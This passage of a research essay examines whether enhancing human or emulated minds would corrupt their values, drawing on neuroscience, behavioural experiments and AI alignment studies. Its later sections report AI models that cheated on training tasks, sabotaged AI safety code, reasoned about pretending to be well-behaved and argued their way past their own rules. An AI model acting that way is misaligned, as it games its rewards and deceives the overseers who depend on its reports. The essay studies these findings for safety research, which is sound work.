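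Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. The easiest way to reduce the human share of the work is to stop checking things. Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the automated filter is reliable, but people's control over the work is then limited by how well the filter works.

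Another answer is that autonomous systems also have to wait for experiments. Suppose the two weeks of human work in the safety project are followed by two weeks of experiments that nobody can speed up. The project can then go at most five times faster without people and 2.5 times faster with them, so the autonomous system is only twice as fast. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other limits disappear. Speed also matters little if the research is bad. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

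Making the people faster would also help. If emulations running at five times human speed did the human part of the project, the maximum speedup for the whole project would rise from five times to 25. This makes the case for emulation stronger than the extra hours of thought alone would suggest, because those hours would go to the work that delays everything else. The argument depends on emulations being ready before AI can do that work well enough by itself.

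If human checkers did 20% of a ten-year project, it would take about two years even with Shulman's fast emulations doing the rest. A fully autonomous project running at the same speed would take about five weeks. If both could do the job, the human-led project would need a lead of roughly two years, or an agreement that holds its rivals back.

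## Arguments that enhancement changes what a mind wants

A project that gains enough time to enhance a mind carefully still has to keep that mind's values intact. Bostrom warned in 2014 that enhancement might corrupt those values but said little about how. Other writers describe at least six ways this could happen, and a perfect brain scan would prevent only some of them.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that any preferences an AI has about the world will become distorted as it repeatedly improves itself, even if we agree with them at the start. He wants to build AI that has no such preferences and defers to its operators. That approach isn't available for augmentation, which starts with a mind that already has preferences. A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* made a similar point about people, that it isn't obvious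 how to raise anyone's intelligence without changing what they want.

### Skill without character

In January 2009 Yudkowsky argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. Strengthening one part changes the balance between them, which may alter someone's personality even if that part works better.

One of his examples is Williams syndrome, a condition caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with it struggle with arithmetic and shapes but talk fluently and are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of this to the frontal cortex, which is roughly normal in size but large compared with the shrunken back of the brain, so its signals dominate. If Deacon is right, enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex might cause a similar imbalance, and an intelligence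 test would show only the improvement.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that some changes should preserve the balance, such as speeding up every part of a brain by the same factor, because each part would still receive its usual signals. This favours emulation, since a program can run faster without any other change. Someone objected that the brain learns by linking events that happen close together in time, so a faster brain might learn badly from a world that hasn't sped up. Simulated surroundings could be sped up to match, but people outside the simulation couldn't.

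### Temptations the old character never faced

The computer engineer Wei Dai described a broader worry in two posts from December 2018, listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. A machine-learning system often fails on inputs unlike its training data, and people can design inputs that fool it. Dai sees no reason to think human values are different. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations and often behave badly just outside it. He calls such weaknesses human safety problems. The wiki entry *Human safety problem* quotes a description that compares a person to "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands".

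For example, a scientist may never have read her colleagues' private messages because she has never had their passwords. If enhancement lets her break into any account, she must choose every day whether to read them, and her clean record is little evidence of what she will do. Dai adds that well-meaning AI helpers could cause similar trouble by giving people power faster than their morals can adjust, or by finding a pleasure so strong that nobody can resist it.

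One researcher answered that people can also reason explicitly, which has served them well in conditions very unlike those they evolved in. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other but pointed out that both can err in the same direction, as they do in cults. The researcher's answer is more convincing if a person's abilities grow slowly and she can talk things over with others than if she becomes far more capable overnight.

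### Speed, isolation and copying

An emulation could live under conditions that no human has experienced. If she ran a thousand times faster than people, a two-day weekend would last five and a half years for her, and she would wait nearly 17 hours for a friend outside who took one minute to answer a question. She might also know that her manager will copy her for an afternoon's work and then switch the copy off.

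Dai uses a thought experiment to illustrate how poorly intuition prepares us for life as an emulation. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down if he saves it first? Does it matter if he never intends to resume it, or if an identical game is running elsewhere? An emulation would face these questions about herself, with intuitions about death that developed when nobody could save or duplicate a person.

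Developers could reduce the strain by controlling her surroundings. Dai suggested placing emulations in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with other people. An AI's final goal could then be whatever they would conclude after long reflection. Since running them for that long would cost too much, the AI would learn from ordinary people at first and stop relying on them if their values became corrupted. One reader objected that he would rather trust people who were living through a situation, but he withdrew the objection when another pointed out that the sheltered people could choose any experience they needed.

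Running the emulation more slowly would also help. At five times human speed, she would experience a weekend as ten days, which is bearable, but she would lose most of the extra thinking time that made emulation attractive.

### Competition between copies

A population's values can change even if no individual's do. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy in which employers can copy any emulated worker. Competition drives wages down towards the cost of running an emulation, and most emulations are copies of a few exceptionally productive people and spend most of their time working.

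Suppose 99 of every 100 emulations are copies of someone who stops work in the evening, and the other is a copy of someone who never stops. If the workaholic's copies multiply 10% more than the rest in each round of copying, they make up about half the population after 48 rounds and 99% after 96.

In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom described a bleaker outcome, in which minds that handed their thinking over to efficient specialised programs might outcompete those that remained whole. Keeping a human-like mind would be a hobby, like growing vegetables for fun. The result could be a society more complex than ours that contains nobody whose welfare matters. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) includes this scenario among several in which competition favours minds without human constraints.

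The pressure is weaker if a government limits copying or one project is far enough ahead to ignore its rivals. Eth also expected people to copy those they thought more ethical than themselves. But a project can select for the wrong traits without outside competition. If its managers keep restarting whichever copy produced the most results last week, they will favour copies that cut corners.

Living people could face a similar race. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Enhancement and obsolescence* that people born a few years later might have abilities far better than those earlier enhancements provided. He concludes that it might be rational to prefer that some enhancements not exist, to avoid an "enhanced rat race". People hurrying to keep up would also have less time to notice how their last upgrade had changed them.

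### Changing one's mind

A more intelligent person will probably think further about her values and may revise them. People already travel, study and have children, knowing that these experiences will change what they care about, and are often glad afterwards. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay concluded that we wouldn't mind if enhancement changed our goals too. Others answered that ordinary life rarely turns anyone into a sadist, and that being content afterwards proves little, because someone who deleted her own intelligence wouldn't regret it either.

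In the comments on Dai's posts, one participant argued that the danger comes from reflection and that gut feelings keep people safe. A grand theory may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, while people's gut feeling is that killing so many is wrong. Dai thought gut feelings were unreliable in unfamiliar situations, but he came to see reflection and gut feelings as checks on each other.

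Enhancement could weaken that check. A cleverer person can argue better for the killing without feeling any more revulsion at it. But people have also overcome much cruelty towards foreigners and minorities by reasoning past their fear or disgust. A method that always prevented such reasoning from changing an enhanced person's values would preserve the original person's mistakes as well as her decency.

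### Groups that change while their members stay the same

Bostrom's list of things to enhance includes organizations. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay about how small concessions add up, shows how a group's decisions can change even if its members' opinions don't. In its example, a country has 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and the other 49% are atheists who hate religion. The religions don't care for one another, so they let the government ban three of them. If the banned groups drop out of politics, the atheists outnumber the remaining believers 49 to 48 and can ban the rest.

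Growth alone can have a similar effect. If everyone in a laboratory is willing to approve a component with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a project that grows to 200 such components will carry a far higher risk than anyone there would have accepted for the whole project.

Fixed rules offer some protection. The religions could have promised at the start to defend one another, and the laboratory could set a limit on total risk. But somebody has to see the danger while the group can still agree on a rule.

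### Gandhi and the pill

The main argument on the other side is that a mind will try to protect its own values. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee that he would kill if he took it.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied the same reasoning to machines. A book-loving AI that let someone give it the goal of burning books would then work against everything it had wanted. Omohundro therefore expects advanced AI systems to study themselves closely before changing themselves, and to write down their goals explicitly so that later versions can keep them.

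Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. It is safe for an agent to be able to modify itself only if it foresees the effects of its changes and judges the future by its present goals. Gandhi meets both conditions, but if he judged the future by the goals he would have after taking the pill, he might welcome it, since he could be very satisfied with his life as a murderer.

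Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* points out that wanting to preserve one's values is different from being able to. An agent may not know which changes would preserve them. Gandhi knows what his pill does, but nobody can tell him exactly what a larger frontal cortex would do. An AI of the kind Omohundro describes could at least check that its written goals had not changed. A person can't make a comparable check, because her values are spread through a brain that nobody can read.

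She might also take a risk knowingly. Suppose that an upgrade would let Gandhi save 1,000 lives a year instead of 100, but has a 5% chance of turning him into someone who takes 1,000 lives a year. On average he would save

0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 900,

so if he cares only about the number of lives, he should accept.

His caution also fails when the change is gradual. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million for each pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He takes five, because he is sure that a Gandhi with 95% of his reluctance would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. But the 95% Gandhi is happy to go down to 90%, and after twenty such rounds he has $100 million and no reluctance left.

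The essay's remedy is for Gandhi to commit himself before he starts, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. An enhancement project could similarly compare each new version of a mind with the original, not just with the version before it. With an emulation, the developers could keep a saved copy of the original person and let her veto new versions. However, each new version would be better than the last at persuading her, and she might not understand what she was approving.

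Agents under pressure may also agree to change their goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, gives the example of a system so poor that it takes a marketer's money to start promoting products. A defeated system might accept partly altered goals to avoid destruction. An emulation whose employer pays for the computers she runs on could face similar pressure.

### Who decides whether a change is corruption

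Suppose a change counts as corruption only if the original mind would reject it on informed reflection. This test gives the earlier self authority, which often makes sense. A comment on the forum post *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* imagines someone sneaking into your house tonight to rewire you as a mass murderer. Even if you knew this would happen, you wouldn't buy knives today to help your future self.

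But the earlier self may be ignorant or prejudiced. A slaveholder might be appalled to learn that enhancement would turn him into an abolitionist. The requirement of informed reflection is meant to handle such cases, but giving him enough information to judge the change may itself alter what he wants.

The later self understands more but has a conflict of interest, because she judges the change by the values it gave her. Outsiders can compare the two selves but have interests of their own. An employer, for example, might call a worker's new refusal to work nights a malfunction. Dai admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, particularly if they were trying to manipulate him. He also thought it was unclear how anyone could reliably tell manipulation from useful information.

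It may be easier to judge how a mind's values changed than whether the new values are right. Developers could give several copies of an emulation the same evidence and arguments, in a different order for each, and keep the copies apart. If nearly all of them reached the same new view, that view would be less likely to depend on what they heard first. If they reached different views, no single copy's conclusion would deserve much trust. The test wouldn't detect a flaw that all the copies shared, but it wouldn't require anyone to decide in advance which values are right.

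### Improving people's morals on purpose

Some philosophers think the starting values need to change. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer would be dangerous without also making them morally better, and they developed the argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They reason that great harm is easier to do than great good, so a few malicious people with enough knowledge could cause a catastrophe. They recommend research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

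Benson-Tilsen starts from the same premise but concludes that extra intelligence favours people trying to help. Both views could be right, because enhancement might do more good than harm on average and still increase the chance that one person causes a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu's worry therefore applies most strongly to widespread enhancement.

Moral enhancement doesn't have to corrupt a person, who may want the change herself, as when someone asks for a treatment to make her more patient. But the philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that good moral judgment depends on a balance between capacities such as empathy and reasoning. He thinks it is fairly safe to bring a weak capacity up to the normal human level, but that raising one far beyond that level may distort the influence of the others. Someone with extraordinary empathy might be unable to refuse the person in front of her,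 even if helping him would hurt a thousand people she cannot see.

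## Evidence on whether enhancement changes values

Nobody has made a mind superintelligent and then examined what it wanted. The nearest evidence comes from patients whose treatment affects the brain, from people who gain power or rely on AI, and from AI systems that developers train further. Very little of it involves anyone becoming more intelligent.

### Treatments that act on the brain

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses both to control movement and to respond to rewards. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, to help with movement. Some of these patients develop impulse-control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

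Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 Parkinson's patients in Luxembourg and found an impulse control disorder in 15.4% of the 253 taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of the 217 not taking them. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found such disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose, which makes it more likely that the drugs are responsible.

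The Spanish patients who developed these problems were also more likely to have been impulsive before they fell ill. So the drugs may strengthen an existing tendency, much as Danaher feared that enhancement would exaggerate a person's flaws.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found impulse-control disorders in nine of 217 patients at a Shanghai clinic. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one such behaviour, but the survey counted binge eating and excessive hobbies as well as gambling. Most behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking the drugs than in those still on them. This suggests the change is at least partly reversible, although the people who stopped may have differed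 in other ways.

These studies don't show whether the patients' values changed or only their self-control. A man who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it still wants what he wanted before, and he can ask his doctor for help. If he has come to think that gambling is a fine way to live, he won't ask. An enhancement project would therefore have much more trouble noticing a change in values than a change in self-control.

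The evidence on deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain, is more disputed. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, describes reports of patients who became hypersexual or apathetic. But Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point to a lack of randomized trials. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, argue that even the study designs critics have asked for may not reveal whether stimulation causes the changes directly. For example, patients often take less medication after the operation, which can also make them apathetic.

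Some results are reassuring. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients chose the traits they most feared losing, and they and their care partners rated those traits before and after surgery. The ratings rose on average, perhaps because relief from the disease let people be more like themselves. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that stimulation did not significantly alter patients' values, as measured by the activities they preferred. Preferred activities are a crude measure of values, because someone can keep enjoying gardening while caring less about her neighbours.

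Common drugs can also affect personality. In a 2009 trial with 240 depressed adults, the psychologist Tony Tang and colleagues found that the antidepressant paroxetine reduced neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed) nearly seven times as much as a placebo did in patients whose depression had improved equally. A 2010 experiment by the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues came closer to testing values. In emotionally vivid hypothetical dilemmas, healthy volunteers who took a single dose of another antidepressant, citalopram, became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. The experiment did not test whether they would have acted differently in real life.

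None of these treatments was meant to increase intelligence. They show that changing the brain for one purpose can alter motives as a side effect, which is a good reason to be careful with drugs and implants for enhancement. But they don't show how often a successful enhancement would do so.

### Ability and power

If intelligence itself changed people's values, cleverer people might behave differently toward others. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They grouped players by intelligence test score. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation rose to nearly 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the others.

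This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the cleverer players had probably worked out that cooperating was in their interest when they would meet the same partner again. A superintelligence that could take everything in one move would have no such reason to cooperate. The experiment also compared different people, so it can't show what would happen to one person's values as her intelligence rose.

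Evidence on how power affects people is mixed. In a 2010 study of 42 people, holding an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes appeared to raise testosterone and make people take more risks. When other researchers repeated the study in 2015 with 200 people, participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking did not change.

Experiments that give people real control over money are more informative. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders divide payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This supports the worry about new temptations, though the stakes were small and the leaders knew they were in an experiment. Similar limits apply to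 Soares's example of a mock dictator of a town.

### People who rely on AI

Cyborgs and assisted overseers keep their own brains, so AI can change their values only through what they read and do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They used AI models to identify conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, and those in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions.

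Severe cases of each were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. A safety researcher is therefore probably at low risk when using a model to write code, but may be at higher risk when asking it what a good future would look like.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened, such as users who regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), but no cases of distorted value judgments. However, their method depends partly on regret, and a person who had fully adopted the AI's values would not feel any, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that people's values are safe.

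Users gave the riskier conversations more positive ratings than average. A company that trains its model to earn good ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also worry that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work expresses human values less faithfully, which would be a serious problem for cyborgism.

A person may also lose the skills she needs to check the AI. A 2025 study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI. After they got used to it, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always harmful,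 since few people with satellite navigation need to steer by the stars. But an overseer needs to be able to judge the work without help, or she can't tell when the assistant is wrong.

#### How persuasive AI is, and how long the effect lasts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters did not improve significantly after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

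Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it said. It made about 37 factual claims in each conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

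Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These effects were on opinions about policies, which can change without changing a person's deeper values. Still, a cyborg would work with a model every day, so she might be persuaded again long before the effect wore off. An overseer could reduce this risk by making her assistant send short messages slowly. Loom users could not easily do this, because they depend on reading many continuations at once.

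### Training that spoils a well-behaved model

Developers can take an AI that behaves acceptably, train it further and measure what changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

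*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would secretly give someone bad code, and then acted like that character in other contexts too.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, and subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. When they compared the model's internal activity before and after training, they found that one pattern had become more active in the misaligned models. They called it the "toxic persona" because it was normally active on quotations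 from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of misaligned answers of 27% to 35% for models trained on medical, financial and sports data. But Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same set of answers in different ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% to 5.9% of its answers counted as misaligned. Some of what researchers measure is therefore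 probably general damage from unusual training. A rate of 30% is too high to dismiss as such damage, although the studies used different models and graders.

#### Cheating that spreads

Betley's experiment deliberately used bad examples. A more realistic danger is that developers accidentally reward a model for cheating while training it to get better at something. In 2025 Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes. Once the models learned to cheat, they also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to help with code for an AI safety project, one model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to be well-behaved.

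The most effective remedy was for the developers to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got the same result with the open model Llama-3.3-70B, though they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance. Before teaching it to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described such cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model agreed when questioned and stuck to this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on their scale compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A mind's answers about its values before enhancement may therefore be a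 poor guide to how enhancement will change those values.

#### Whether a good character resists

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model's good character survives training that rewards acting against it. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules, including one to avoid harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

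Without the rules, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With the rules, it had reached only 60% by then, but the two shares were about equal after 120 steps. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with rules reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the model without rules. Reminding the models of their rules did not restore their refusals.

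So a mind can keep its stated principles and still find reasons to act against them. This weakens any test that asks an enhanced mind whether its new behaviour fits its old values, because the mind may sincerely argue that it does even when it doesn't.

Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behavior in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual training with realistic conversations that rewarded honesty, caution and similar traits. The model did better than one with only the usual training on 44 of 53 other alignment tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average, and significantly worse on three. When the extra conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. It was also harder to make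 it misbehave afterwards with bad medical advice. OpenAI designed both the training and some of the tests, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

The damage can also be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to almost completely remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

### Drift during a conversation

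A model's character can also change without further training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and compared their internal activity with that of the usual helpful assistant. They used the main difference to measure how closely a model was behaving like the assistant. The models stayed close to that character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about whether the AI was conscious. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to give harmful answers, although many of the other characters were harmless.

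Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for how assistant-like the activity can become. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the direction of the scale and τ is the minimum, the software replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position on the scale. Suppose that *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5. A model at 7 is left alone, while one at 2 is 3 below the minimum, so the software adds 3*v* and brings it back to 5. This cut harmful answers to requests designed to change the model's character by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on four standard tests. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums set using English don't work properly in other languages.

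Developers could in principle do something similar with an emulation, since they could read and change all its activity. But they would first have to find the pattern in a human brain that corresponds to being a decent person, and nobody knows whether there is one.

### Why a model is only a partial analogy for a person

The helpful assistant is one of many characters a language model can play, so a little training can replace it with another. A person normally has one character, supported by decades of habit and by people who know her. Reading 6,000 examples of bad code would be unlikely to make her malicious. If enhancement did corrupt her values, 120 good examples would probably not restore them.

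The methods also differ. Training a model with rewards makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, including cheating. Running an emulation faster or giving someone better memory doesn't reward any particular behaviour. The analogy is closer if an employer keeps adjusting an emulation to get more work out of it, as Shulman imagined.

It is also unclear whether models have values in the sense that people do. *Value Drifts* (2025) uses the term "value drift" for changes in the values a model expresses, such as a shift from a neutral to a supportive stance on stopping immigration. Such a change might be as superficial as a change of style.

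These results are direct evidence about proposals that use trained models. Christiano's helpers, imitations of people built on language models, and automated researchers would all go through this kind of training, and any of them could change in these ways.

### Which mechanisms have support

The mechanism with the best direct evidence in people is that changing one part of the brain can upset the balance between the others. Dopamine agonists do this in some patients, though these patients are ill and the drugs don't make them smarter. There is also direct evidence that further training can change an AI's character and that AI can shift people's opinions, at least for a while.

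For the other ways enhancement could change values, the only evidence is by analogy. Leaders in laboratory games became greedier with more power, and AI models drifted from their usual character in unusual conversations, but neither faced temptations like those of a superintelligence. Rewarding a model for results resembles competition between copies, because both favour whatever succeeds over what anyone intended. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents were less aligned than single agents, which is weak evidence that a group can be misaligned even when its members aren't. The analogy is weakest for values changing through deeper reflection. People change their opinions when given arguments, but no experiment has tracked people's values as their reasoning greatly improved.

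There is no evidence about the effects of living at a thousand times human speed, or of being copied and switched off. No one has greatly raised a person's general intelligence and then checked whether their values changed.
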